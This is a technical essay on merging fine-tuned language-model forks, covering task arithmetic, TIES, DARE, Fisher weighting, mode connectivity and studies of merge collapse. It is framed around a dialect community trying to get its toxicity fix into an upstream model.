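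There is no sign that DeepSeek adopted Perplexity's change. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, and *DeepSeek's updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that an independent developer had found it less likely to discuss contentious subjects. That July, *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (Global Voices, 2025) also described censorship in Chinese models as tightening. DeepSeek could have downloaded the fork's weights, which Perplexity had released under a permissive licence. But Chinese regulations require AI services to produce "accurate" content, which in practice means following official sources, so DeepSeek had legal reasons to keep the behaviour that Perplexity considered a fault.

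### Who decides that the repair worked

Testing whether fine-tuning has fixed a complaint requires someone to decide what the right answer is, and members of a group often disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's responses to prompts about gender. People who rated the same response disagreed in 85 percent of cases, but this figure overstates the conflict because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement.

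A better guide is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For ratings of toxicity it was 0.44 among Black participants, 0.35 among White participants, and 0.38 among both women and men. Belonging to the same broad group therefore did little to make people agree. A community with shared norms might do better, but the dialect speakers shouldn't assume that a few of them can speak for the rest.

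On average, men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did, and models fine-tuned on different groups' ratings behaved differently. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training on the majority's verdict. A group that sends its data upstream would do well to include each person's label, so the maintainer can see where members disagree and the minority's judgements aren't lost.

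A test written by a group may not represent all its members. Respondents to the *WinoQueer* survey were mostly American and younger than the community as a whole, and Black, Hispanic and Native American people were underrepresented. With R1 1776, users disagreed even about the fork's aim. In a discussion on its public page, *Thank you, Perplexity 感谢你,Perplexity*, some praised the company for defending free speech, while another accused it of feeding the model anti-China propaganda and then writing a benchmark to match.

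The dialect speakers can avoid some of these problems with little effort. They could set aside test posts by people who contributed nothing to the training data, and ask members who did not label that data to judge them. The posts should include real insults in the dialect as well as friendly greetings. The speakers should also run the test on the version the forum would use, which will be a model they have never tested if the upstream team merges the fork's weights with its own.

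## How model weights are merged

The simplest way to merge two forks is to average each weight. This halves any change that appears in only one fork. Other methods avoid this, but they usually resolve conflicting changes by comparing their sizes, and they return a merged model without marking where the conflicts were.

### Task vectors and averages

Write θ₀ for the base model's list of weights and θ₁ for a fork's. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the task vector as the difference between them at each weight:

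τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀.

They then added it to the base model after multiplying it by a scaling factor λ:

θ₀ + λτ₁.

With λ = 1 this gives the fork, and with λ = 0.5 it gives a model halfway there. A negative λ moves the model away from what the fork learned. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of outputs that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8 percent to 0.8 percent, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. The dialect speakers should be wary of this method because it relies on toxicity labels, which Xu and colleagues found to be biased against dialects, and a test on Wikipedia text would not reveal whether the model had become worse at handling their dialect.

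Maintainers need a merge only when they have two or more sets of changes to combine, whether from several forks or from a fork and their own team. If there is only one fork, and they have not changed the upstream model since the group copied it, they can release the fork as it is (the equivalent of a fast-forward in Git) or choose a smaller λ.

The plain average of *n* forks is

(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ)/*n* = θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)/*n*.

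Each fork's weights are the base model's weights, θ₀, plus a task vector, which is the change made by fine-tuning. Averaging the weights of *n* forks therefore gives the same result as adding the average of their task vectors to θ₀. Task arithmetic, a method from Ilharco and colleagues, multiplies the sum of the task vectors by λ and adds the result to θ₀, so plain averaging is the case where λ = 1/*n*. No formula gives the best λ, so they chose it by testing on held-out data.

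Adding task vectors can work well when they point in unrelated directions. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors for the image tasks they compared usually did, and that the largest exceptions were between similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition. Two forks that try to change the same behaviour, one to make a filter stricter and the other to relax it, would probably have related vectors too. Good results from merging unrelated skills are therefore weak evidence that a maintainer can merge forks that disagree about what counts as toxic.

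### Why the forks need a common ancestor

The order of the units within a layer of a neural network is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with the weights leading into and out of them, changes the list of weights but not the model's outputs. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, put the number of equivalent orderings at (*n*!)^*L* for *L* layers of *n* units, which is 3,628,800 for a single layer of ten units.

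Suppose one model detects insults with its first unit and greetings with its second, and a separately trained model does the reverse. Averaging their weights produces two units that each respond partly to both. Real units seldom have such distinct functions, but averaging mixes them in the same way. Forks of one base model largely avoid this problem because fine-tuning tends to leave each unit's function unchanged.

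Linear mode connectivity is the property that makes averaging possible. Picture a straight line between two models, made up of every mixture

(1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α running from 0 to 1.

The plain average of two models' weights is the midpoint of the straight line between them. The models are linearly mode connected if the error stays about as low along the whole line as at its ends. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured the barrier between two models as the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends, and counted anything under 2 percentage points as no barrier.

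"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" reports experiments on pairs of image classifiers that started from identical random weights and were trained on the same data in different orders. For all but the smallest network, blending the two copies' weights raised the error to the level of random guessing. Copies that also shared the early part of training could be blended without this rise in error. The small network ResNet-20 needed to share the first 3 percent of training, and the larger ResNet-50 the first 20 percent. Forks of a language model share all of the base model's training, which is a good reason to expect that averaging them will work.

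It is no guarantee, as *Task Vector Descent* (2026) points out. Song and Zheng give an upper limit on the damage. If both models are at a low point of the loss (the error measure that training reduces), the loss of their average exceeds the average of their losses by at most

(*L*/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where *L* here measures how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the distance between two forks therefore quadruples the worst case. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that the barrier between LoRA forks grew as they trained for longer, though it stayed moderate even after heavy overtraining.

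The need for a common ancestor may be weakening. Li (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, joined independently trained, medium-sized language models with almost no loss barrier. The method learns a rearrangement of both models' weights that connects them by a low-loss line without changing what either model computes. This takes extra optimisation. Li also measured success by how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, which is weak evidence of whether a community's fix would survive merging.

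Linear mode connectivity is also weaker evidence that a merge will work for a behavioural fork than for two copies that learned the same task. If the upstream model rates a greeting as an insult and the fork does not, the rating must change somewhere on the straight line between their weights. A low average error on other text does not show whether the model at the midpoint still rates the greeting as an insult.

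### Two forks and three weights

In a model with only three weights, fork A might change them by (0.4, 0.2, 0.3) and fork B by (−0.2, 0.2, 0). The forks change the first weight in opposite directions and the second by the same amount, and only A changes the third.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork A's change | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fork B's change | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
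| Plain average | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Interference | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Sum, with λ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| TIES without trimming | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Averaging keeps the change that both forks made and halves the one that only A made, even though B made no conflicting change. If A were one of ten forks and the other nine had left the third weight alone, averaging would shrink the change from 0.3 to 0.03. Halving the change in a weight doesn't necessarily halve the change in behaviour, so A's users can't predict how the merged model would behave. Adding the task vectors restores the change in the third weight to 0.3, but it increases the change in the second to 0.4, twice the change in either fork.

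*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) defines interference as the variance of the forks' changes at each weight. At the first weight, the average change is 0.1 and each fork is 0.3 from it, so the variance is 0.3² = 0.09. At the second, the forks agree, so there is no interference. At the third, each fork is 0.15 from the average, so the variance is 0.15² = 0.0225.

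The third weight has some interference even though the forks don't change it in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues therefore separate cancellation, which comes from opposite signs, from other interference. By their formula, cancellation accounts for 0.04 of the 0.09 interference at the first weight and none of the interference at the third. They note that a change made by only one fork may contain knowledge that the others lack. A small group's fix for a problem nobody else has worked on would be such a change.

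Their method for repairing bad merges, PRISM, could still remove such a fix. It averages the task vectors and then shrinks every averaged change towards zero, deleting most of those below a threshold that rises with the interference in that layer. Lee and colleagues use it only when a score computed from the weights predicts a bad merge, and they skip the shrinking if cancellation makes up less than 10 percent of all interference. In the example it makes up 36 percent. This share is calculated for the whole merge, so PRISM would shrink the change to the third weight too.

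### How TIES settles a disagreement

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, designed a method to stop averaging from shrinking useful changes. It has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest changes, usually the top 20 percent, and setting the rest to zero.
2. At each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes separately, and elect the sign with the larger total.
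3. Average only the changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros.

Trimming alone barely lowers performance. Across eleven tasks, models that kept only the largest fifth of their changes performed about as well as models that kept them all.

Without the trimming step, TIES elects the positive sign for the first weight in the example, because 0.4 is larger than 0.2. It discards B's negative change and returns 0.4. It returns 0.2 for the second weight, and 0.3 for the third because it ignores B's zero. The result, (0.4, 0.2, 0.3), is identical to fork A, so the merged weights don't show that B was included in the merge.

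TIES would serve the dialect speakers better than averaging if they had made fork A, because it keeps their unopposed change in full, but if they had made fork B, they would lose the only point on which they disagreed with the other group. TIES chooses the direction of each weight's change by the total size of the changes each way, not by the number of people or forks behind them, so one fork that moves a weight by 0.4 outweighs three that each move it by −0.1.

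The size of a change to the weights is a poor measure of its importance, because size also depends on how long and by what method a group trained its fork. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) compares fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The fine-tuning produced a much larger task vector, but the paper warns against treating the smaller one as less important. The two vectors had opposite signs at 45 percent of the weights.

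Plain averaging also favours large changes. *DisTaC* (2025) shows that if one task vector is much longer than another, their average points almost entirely in the longer one's direction. A fork trained on several thousand posts could easily have the shorter vector when merged with a company's own fine-tuning. *Task Alignment* (2026) tries to fix this by scaling every task vector down to the length of the shortest before averaging. In the example, this multiplies A's changes by about 0.53, and the average becomes roughly (0.005, 0.15, 0.08). The changes to the first weight now nearly cancel, but A's unopposed change to the third weight falls to about a quarter of its original size.

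A contributor could also exploit the election. If B's makers tripled their changes before sending them, the first weight would go to −0.6. This might damage their own fork, but a maintainer who accepts strangers' weights should still check how large the changes are. Large merged changes are risky even when everyone is honest. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that as λ rose, TIES quickly moved models far from the base and accuracy fell. It suggests this happens because TIES removes opposing changes that would otherwise cancel out. In the example, the TIES result is twice as long as the plain average.

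### Fisher weighting and DARE

An earlier method gives more say to the fork that depends more on a weight. *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (2021) estimates this with the Fisher information, *F*, which is large when a small change to the weight would alter the model's predictions a lot. The merged value of each weight is

(*F*₁θ₁ + *F*₂θ₂)/(*F*₁ + *F*₂).

Suppose *F* at the first weight is 1 for fork A and 3 for fork B. The merged change is then (1 × 0.4 + 3 × −0.2)/4 = −0.05, so the merged weight moves in B's direction even though B made the smaller change. This would suit a small group with a strong need, but someone has to calculate *F* from examples of what the fork was trained to do. The dialect speakers would have to send either their posts or a file of *F* values as large as the model. The method also treats each weight separately and becomes less reliable as the forks'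 weights diverge.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced DARE, which deletes a random share of each fork's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes 90 percent, it multiplies the remaining changes by ten, so the expected change at each weight stays the same. The fork's internal representations also stay very similar. If two forks each keep a random tenth of their changes, both keep a change to the same weight only 1 percent of the time, so direct conflicts are rare. DARE does not solve the halving problem, because the expected change to the third weight is still 0.15 if a maintainer averages the forks afterwards.

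### Testing the limit proposed by Cao and colleagues

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* that merges fail because the forks' internal representations conflict, and that conflicts between individual weights predict failure poorly. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its hidden state. In their experiments, the distance between two forks' hidden states predicted losses in performance better than any of four measures of conflict between weights.

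They also propose a mathematical limit. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two forks' hidden states, averaged over inputs as a root mean square. The cost of a merge is the mean squared distance from the merged model's hidden states to those of whichever fork it matches worst. According to their introduction, no merge that mixes the forks in fixed proportions can cost less than

Δ² · *d*/(2(*d* + 1)).

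For a language model, *d* is usually in the thousands, so this is almost exactly Δ²/2.

The claim in the introduction is wrong for any hidden state with more than one number, and two forks are enough to show this. If their hidden states are a distance Δ apart, the midpoint is Δ/2 from each. Its squared distance from each is therefore Δ²/4, about half of the supposed minimum.

The theorem and its proof treat the formula as an upper bound on the largest squared distance between the best merge and any fork. For every merge, this largest squared distance is at least Δ²/4, where Δ is the distance between the two forks that are furthest apart. If a merged model were closer than Δ/2 to both of those forks, they would be closer than Δ to each other, which is a contradiction.

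The ceiling comes from Heinrich Jung's 1901 result on the smallest ball that can hold a set of points no more than Δ apart. The ball needs its full size only when *d* + 1 points are all equally far from one another. Few merges involve thousands of forks, and for *N* forks the ball's squared radius is at most Δ²(*N* − 1)/(2*N*), which is Δ²/4 for two forks, Δ²/3 for three and 0.44Δ² for eight. The theorem also states that Δ²/4 is always attainable, but three equally distant forks are a counterexample.

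The proof of the ceiling has two gaps. First, it chooses the proportions of the mixture separately for each input, although a merged model has one set of weights for all inputs. This is easy to fix by treating each fork's hidden states across all inputs as a single point, which gives the formula with *N*. The second gap, which is harder to close, is the assumption that averaging two forks' weights also averages their hidden states. Cao and colleagues derive this from linear mode connectivity, but low loss along the line between the forks' weights does not imply it. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a linear relationship between hidden states as a separate property. The floor of Δ²/4 does not depend on either step.

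A maintainer who mistook the upper bound for a lower bound could reject good contributions. Under Cao and colleagues' test, forks are mergeable only if the upper bound is within the maintainer's tolerance. With Δ = 1 and a tolerance of 0.3, two forks fail because the upper bound is about 0.5, even though the value at their midpoint may be only 0.25.

The floor applies to any single model meant to match both forks, including one that the upstream team trains on both groups' data, so it is not an argument against merging in particular. It also measures distance between hidden states, which does not necessarily correspond to the behaviour a community complained about.

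### What code has and weights lack

If Git treated the three weights in the example as lines of code, it would keep A's change to the third in full and accept the second once, since both forks made the same change. At the first, it would stop and report a conflict. Averaging returns 0.1 there and TIES returns 0.4, but neither method reports the conflict. Lee and colleagues note that common merging methods give no warning of a bad result before someone evaluates the merged model. Their score is meant to give such a warning, and computing the statistics behind it takes about two minutes of processor time for a model with 7 billion weights.

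Reporting every conflict would not help much, because nobody can read a change's purpose from millions of numbers. Git's command for comparing two versions shows the edited lines, but Git-Theta's equivalent lists only the added, modified or removed blocks of weights. Even that requires judgement, since rounding on different machines can slightly alter weights that nobody meant to change. Kandpal and colleagues ignore tiny differences, but they can't guarantee that these don't affect the model's predictions.

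*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an adapter trained to make a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning has changed it. The descriptions were accurate in two small demonstrations, one on hidden behaviours and the other on newly learned facts. If this worked on real forks, it would give a maintainer something like a commit message. However, the maintainer could check the description only by testing the model, whereas a programmer can check a commit message against the code.

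Changes to code are also easier to confine. An edit to one function can break others, but a programmer can search for everything that uses it. Fine-tuning spreads a change across many weights that also serve other purposes. After TIES trims the changes to a fully fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights, 1.4 billion remain. Even a LoRA adapter, once merged into the model, usually changes every weight in the matrices it applies to.

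### When the upstream model has moved on

A community may finish its fork of one version just as the upstream team releases the next. If the team made the new version by training the old one further, the fork and the new release share an ancestor. Adding the fork's task vector to the new release gives that ancestor plus both sets of changes, much as Git does with code. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on successive versions of Meta's Llama and other models. It worked best when the two versions were linearly connected, and could do harm when they were far apart.

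If the team trained the new version from scratch, its units are in a different order, and the fork's changes would be applied to the wrong ones. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) reorders the old model's units to match the new model's, and applies the same reordering to the task vector before adding it. The method first pairs up the attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate words to one another, using a measure that does not depend on the order of units within a head. It then matches the units inside each pair. It needs no data or further training, but finding the best match across all layers at once is computationally intractable, so it uses an approximation. The units of two models trained on different text may also have no exact counterparts.

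Reordering alone can't help if the new model has a different number of units or layers. For that case, *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses a set of sample inputs to look for a change to the new model that affects its layers' outputs in the same way the task vector affected the old model's. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses some examples to identify the parts of the old task vector that should reduce the new model's error on the task, and keeps only those.

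The dialect speakers could avoid these methods by training the new release on their posts, if they still have them. Rinaldi and colleagues note that privacy rules may prevent a group from keeping its data, so the old task vector may be all that remains of the fix. The speakers should test the new release before adding the old task vector to it. If they wanted a weight to increase by 0.4 and the upstream team has already increased it by 0.2, adding the old change in full would bring the total increase to 0.6.

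## What experiments show is lost in merging

Merging models that have each changed a great deal may produce a model that does worse than the base model at almost everything. This kind of collapse is unlikely if the models have changed only a little, but the merged model may keep hardly any of what each had learned. When a community trains a fork on a few thousand posts, merging is probably more likely to weaken its fix than to break the upstream model.

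### How to count a loss

Researchers measure losses against different baselines, and the choice can make the same merge look like a success or a failure. For example, if the upstream model rates 60 percent of the dialect speakers' posts correctly, their fork 90 percent, and the merge 66 percent, the merge is 6 points better than the upstream model but 24 points worse than the fork.

Cao and colleagues compare a merged model with the fork. By their measure this merge has lost 27 percent, because 66/90 is about 0.73. Lee and colleagues compare it with the base model, and by that standard the merge is harmless, since it beats the base by 6 points. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, define a measure called retention:

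(merged − base)/(fork − base).

Here the ratio is 6/30, so the merge keeps 20 percent of the fork's improvement. The speakers should care most about this figure. It would be 0 if the merge discarded their change entirely, and negative if the merge made the model worse at their dialect.

### Eight models at once

Cao and colleagues mostly merged eight models at a time. In one set of experiments, they used eight base models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's T5 families. They fine-tuned eight copies of each, one for each of eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They then merged each base model's eight copies by five methods: plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE, and SLERP, which moves between models along an arc instead of a straight line. Averaged over the tasks, the merged models scored 13 to 34 percent lower than the fine-tuned copies with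 four of the methods, and 21 to 66 percent lower with DARE.

The losses behind these averages vary widely between tasks. When the researchers averaged the eight copies of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones fell only from 96.0 to 94.5 percent. On WNLI, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, it fell from 78.9 to 19.7 percent, much worse than guessing between the two possible answers. WNLI's usual validation set has only 71 questions, though, so the exact figure is unreliable.

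In the other set of experiments, Cao and colleagues took 64 adapters for the model Mistral-7B from a public collection, formed 25 random groups of eight, and merged each group by averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. In two thirds of the groups, the worst-hit task lost more than 30 percent. Only one group kept every task within 10 percent of its adapter's own score. Some tasks improved, including one that gained 17 percent when its group was merged by averaging.

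Collapse depends on the tasks, as the researchers conclude, but their claim that it hardly depends on the method is too strong. Their statistical tests found enormous differences in loss between tasks and no significant difference between methods (p = 0.58 on GLUE and 0.99 on the adapters). But DARE lost more than any other method on six of the eight base models, and on Llama 3.1 8B it lost 66 percent, compared with 22 percent for averaging. The researchers did not use DARE on the 25 adapter groups, so those results could not show this. It would be safer to say that the better methods all fail on the same tasks.

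The GLUE results don't show that the tasks are incompatible with each other. Each task was always merged with the same seven others, so the results can't distinguish a task that merges badly with those seven from one that merges badly with anything.

### Predicting a collapse

Lee and colleagues tested their warning score on 22 merges of two to eight models each, from four model families. They compared each merged model with its base model on six benchmarks. Seven merges were destructive, meaning that the average score fell more than 10 points below the base model's or perplexity rose above 100. The other 15 stayed within about a point of the base model or beat it.

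The score is

*c*√(*I*/*K*),

where *I* is the average interference at each weight, *K* is the number of models, and *c* is the factor by which they multiply the averaged change before adding it to the base model. The formula treats disagreement between the models as random noise. Averaging *K* independent sources of noise divides its variance by *K*, and *c* scales whatever is left. Lee and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0019 after measuring nine of the merges and then kept it fixed.

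Five of the seven destructive merges scored above the threshold, and none of the harmless ones did. The researchers also predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before evaluating them and got 12 right. Nine of the 14 were harmless, so predicting "harmless" every time would have got nine right. Both mistakes were destructive merges that the researchers had expected to be harmless, which is the worse kind of mistake for a maintainer.

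They also showed that further training can stop two models from merging well. They trained one copy of a small Qwen model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the merged model averaged 55.4, close to the base model's 56.1. They then trained both copies on about another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each copy got better at its own material, but the merged model's average fell to 35.8, as the researchers had predicted.

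This is fairly good news for a maintainer who receives a small fork, because training on a few thousand posts would normally change a model much less than training on a billion words. Lee and colleagues scored 28 more pairs of public models, none of which included a coding specialist, and every pair scored below half the threshold. However, a low score does not guarantee that a merge will work. Lee and colleagues failed to predict two collapses, and one of these, a merge of a maths model with a finance model, also scored below half the threshold. Its average fell from 68.1 to 37.0.

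The harmless merges may have kept little of what individual contributors changed. Lee and colleagues average the changes from *K* models, then by default multiply the result by *c* = 1/*K*. A change made by only one of two models therefore keeps no more than a quarter of its strength, and a change made by only one of eight keeps no more than 1/64. Their merge of eight models scored 68.0, against 68.1 for the base model, but almost everything the eight had learned could have been lost without affecting that result.

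### What PRISM gives up

Lee and colleagues designed PRISM to repair merges that would otherwise collapse. Their main test combined two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one specialised in maths and the other in code. The table gives the average over six general benchmarks and the scores on three tests that require the model to write out its answer.

| | Six-task mean | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH-500) | Code (HumanEval) |
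|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.0 | 83.8 | 38.2 | 56.7 |
| Maths model | 61.5 | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 |
| Code model | 64.8 | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 49.5 | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| Merged by TIES | 61.1 | 65.8 | 24.6 | 17.7 |
| Merged by PRISM | 67.8 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 |

Task arithmetic severely degraded the model, and PRISM brought the six-task mean back almost to the base model's 68.0. But both specialists score below the base model on that mean, so it is a poor measure of what either had to offer. On competition maths, PRISM's model scored 30.2, compared with 53.6 for the maths model and 38.2 for the base. It therefore retained (30.2 − 38.2)/(53.6 − 38.2), or −52 percent, of the maths model's improvement. A maintainer who wanted stronger maths would have been better off rejecting the merge and keeping the base model.

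PRISM avoids collapse by discarding nearly everything. It deletes every averaged change below a threshold, which for each layer is

λ = σ√(2 ln *n*),

where σ is the square root of the layer's average interference and *n* is the number of weights it is merging there. It moves the larger changes towards zero by λ. With about 100 million weights in a layer, λ is about six times σ, and very few changes are that large. A backup rule therefore lowers the threshold so that about 0.1 percent of the changes in each block of weights survive. In the maths and code merge this rule applied in every layer, so the interference did not determine how much PRISM kept. Doubling or tripling λ produced an identical model.

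The remaining change is only 2.2 percent as large as the plain average. To check whether small size alone explained the result, Lee and colleagues shrank every averaged change equally until the total was just as small. That model scored 68.1 on the six tasks, about the same as PRISM's model. Greedy Soup, which adds a model only if doing so improves predictions on some sample text, also scored about the same. It added neither specialist and returned the base model.

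When the researchers ran the coding tests in a different format, PRISM solved 65.9 percent of HumanEval, compared with 62.8 percent for the base model and 62.2 percent for equal shrinking. HumanEval has 164 problems, so PRISM's lead over the base model is about five problems. PRISM may transfer a little of the specialists' abilities, but mainly it avoids harm by merging very little.

PRISM also did not help with the two collapses that the score missed. In both, opposite signs accounted for less than 10 percent of the interference, and below that threshold PRISM skips the shrinking and returns the plain average.

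### What causes the damage

Cao and colleagues and Lee and colleagues seem to disagree about whether a collapse can be predicted from the weights. Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of their GLUE copies of Qwen2.5-3B and compared the losses with four measures of conflict between weights. None of the four correlated significantly with the losses under any merging method, but the distance between the two models' hidden states did under every method except DARE.

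Cao and colleagues report only the p-values. If each of the 28 pairs supplied one data point, the best result for hidden states (p = 0.001) corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, and the best result for a weight measure (p = 0.085) corresponds to about 0.33. The weights may therefore contain a weaker signal that the sample was too small to confirm.

The researchers also tried using hidden states to choose which adapters to merge. In one group of eight adapters, the worst-hit task lost 71 percent under TIES. Replacing that task's adapter with either of two that had more similar hidden states cut the group's worst loss to 18 or 19 percent. But removing the worst performer would probably have reduced the worst loss whichever adapter replaced it, and the researchers report no random replacements for comparison.

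Lee and colleagues found that an interference score computed from the weights was a strong predictor of destructive merges. They rated each predictor by the probability that it ranks a random destructive merge above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The interference score reached 0.98. The share of interference that comes from opposite signs scored only 0.25, so merges with more sign conflict tended to be safer. The merge with the largest share, 72 percent, combined eight lightly trained models and was harmless. A merge of Qwen's code model with the instruction-following version of the same model collapsed, although its share was about 1 percent.

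These findings are more consistent than they appear. All four of Cao and colleagues' weight measures are ratios or angles, so they would stay the same if all the changes in both models were twice as large, whereas Lee and colleagues' interference score would double. The total size of the changes, ignoring any disagreement, correctly separated all 22 of Lee and colleagues' merges, including the two collapses that the interference score missed. This suggests that large changes are more dangerous than conflicting ones, but Lee and colleagues noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new merges.

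The two code models, for example, had made almost the same changes to the base model, so the average of their changes was close to either one. Lee and colleagues added half of that average to the base model, but only to each layer's feed-forward weights, which process each word separately. They left the attention weights alone. The result averaged 39.3, compared with 68.1 for the base model. Conflict between the two models' changes can hardly explain the drop, since the changes were so similar. More likely, adding half of a very large change to only part of a model does not give half of the improvement.

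Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tested the role of conflict by trying to remove it. If two changes, A and B, simply added up inside a model, then at every layer the hidden states *h* would satisfy

*h*(A and B) − *h*(A) − *h*(B) + *h*(neither) = 0.

The remainder is the interaction between the changes. Zhu ran the same prompts through all four versions of a small Qwen model and subtracted the interaction from the merged model's hidden states as it ran. The merged model had already collapsed at coding, and removing the entire interaction just before the output did not change its score in any of the three training runs. Adding the same amount again destroyed the coding ability that remained. The interaction could therefore do harm, but it had not caused this collapse, and Zhu concludes that the damage comes from the individual changes.

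Repeating the experiment on a 7-billion-weight model recovered at most 4 percent of the loss, although only one of the three runs met Zhu's definition of a collapse. Zhu's conclusion, drawn from intervening in the model rather than from correlation, agrees with what Lee and colleagues' data suggest about size.

Zhu also gives maintainers a reason to distrust interference measured from a model's output. One such measure divides the interaction's effect on the next word by the separate effects of the two changes. Wrapping the prompts in an ordinary instruction template cut this ratio about twentyfold. The template had made the separate effects about 13 times larger, while the interaction had not shrunk. In the small model, the ratio ranked the best merging method last. Measures taken from hidden states ranked the methods correctly at both model sizes, which supports Cao and colleagues' decision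 to examine those states.

### Which fixes survive

Even when a merge doesn't collapse, some changes last better than others. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Will it Merge?* using fixes to single mistakes. They found 824 factual questions that Llama-3.2-3B got wrong, and for each one trained an adapter on the Wikipedia page about its subject. This corrected the answer in 639 cases. They then repeatedly merged each successful adapter with random sets of the others and recorded how often the merged model still got that adapter's question right.

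Fixes lasted best where the base model was already close to giving the right answer, and worst where it strongly favoured a wrong one. The size of the weight change made almost no difference here, perhaps because all the adapters were small.

The researchers found the same pattern among 81 adapters trained on whole tasks, but that evidence is weaker because they scored those adapters by the merged model's accuracy. Even if merging erased an adapter completely, its score would still be high if the base model already did the task well. The experiment with single mistakes avoids this problem because the base model had every question wrong.

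The result is discouraging for the dialect speakers. Their fix matters because the upstream model is bad at their dialect, and fixes survived worst on tasks the base model did badly. Rahamim and colleagues partly remedied this by giving adapters for those tasks more weight in the average, which preserved more of the weak tasks with little or no loss on the strong ones. A maintainer could do the same for a community's fork, but would first have to accept the community's test as a fair measure of how badly the model does.

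Rahamim and colleagues argue that a change's durability depends mainly on the change itself, not on what a maintainer merges it with. Their evidence is that the most durable fixes survived equally well among durable and fragile partners. But they chose those fixes because they had survived every earlier merge, so we would expect them to survive again. Fixes that survive only some merges would have been a better test.

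Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Mergeability* that how well a model merges is not a property of the model alone. They fine-tuned an image model separately on each of 20 classification tasks, merged all 190 pairs by five methods, and tested which of 28 measures of how two models relate predicted a successful merge. The best predictors varied with the merging method, and some measures predicted better merges with one method and worse merges with another. The most consistent predictors compared the models' gradients, which are the directions in which further training would push the weights. The predictions correlated with the real outcomes at between 0.45 and 0.70, which is good enough to rank candidates roughly but not to promise a contributor that a merge will work. The experiments covered only image classifiers, so whether the findings hold for language models remains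 open.

Contributors would benefit from learning early that a fork will not merge, while they can still change how they train it. Tang and colleagues propose a way to predict this from only the first 10 percent of training. They report that using the predictor to decide what to merge keeps 91 percent of the adapters' improvements, compared with 71 percent for averaging. However, these figures come from a simulation and small pilot runs. Because the researchers designed the simulation to make early signals more informative as training goes on, it cannot show that this happens in real models.

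### Moving a fix to a newer release

A fix that survives one merge must also survive the next upstream release. Lin and colleagues tested this in a setting similar to the dialect speakers'. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on about 15,000 examples in each of three languages, then added the resulting changes to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without further training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing would score about 25%.

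| | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.0, fine-tuned | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 with the old change | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

Results differed by language. Llama 3.1 was worse at Turkish than the version before it, and adding the old fork's change raised it to exactly the fork's score. Turkish speakers could have moved to the new release without losing their fix, but would have gained nothing on this test. In Malagasy, the new release with the old change beat both the old fork and the new release alone. In Sinhala, Llama 3.1 already outscored the fork, and adding the old change lowered its score by 0.7 points, so a group in that position would do better to retire its fork.

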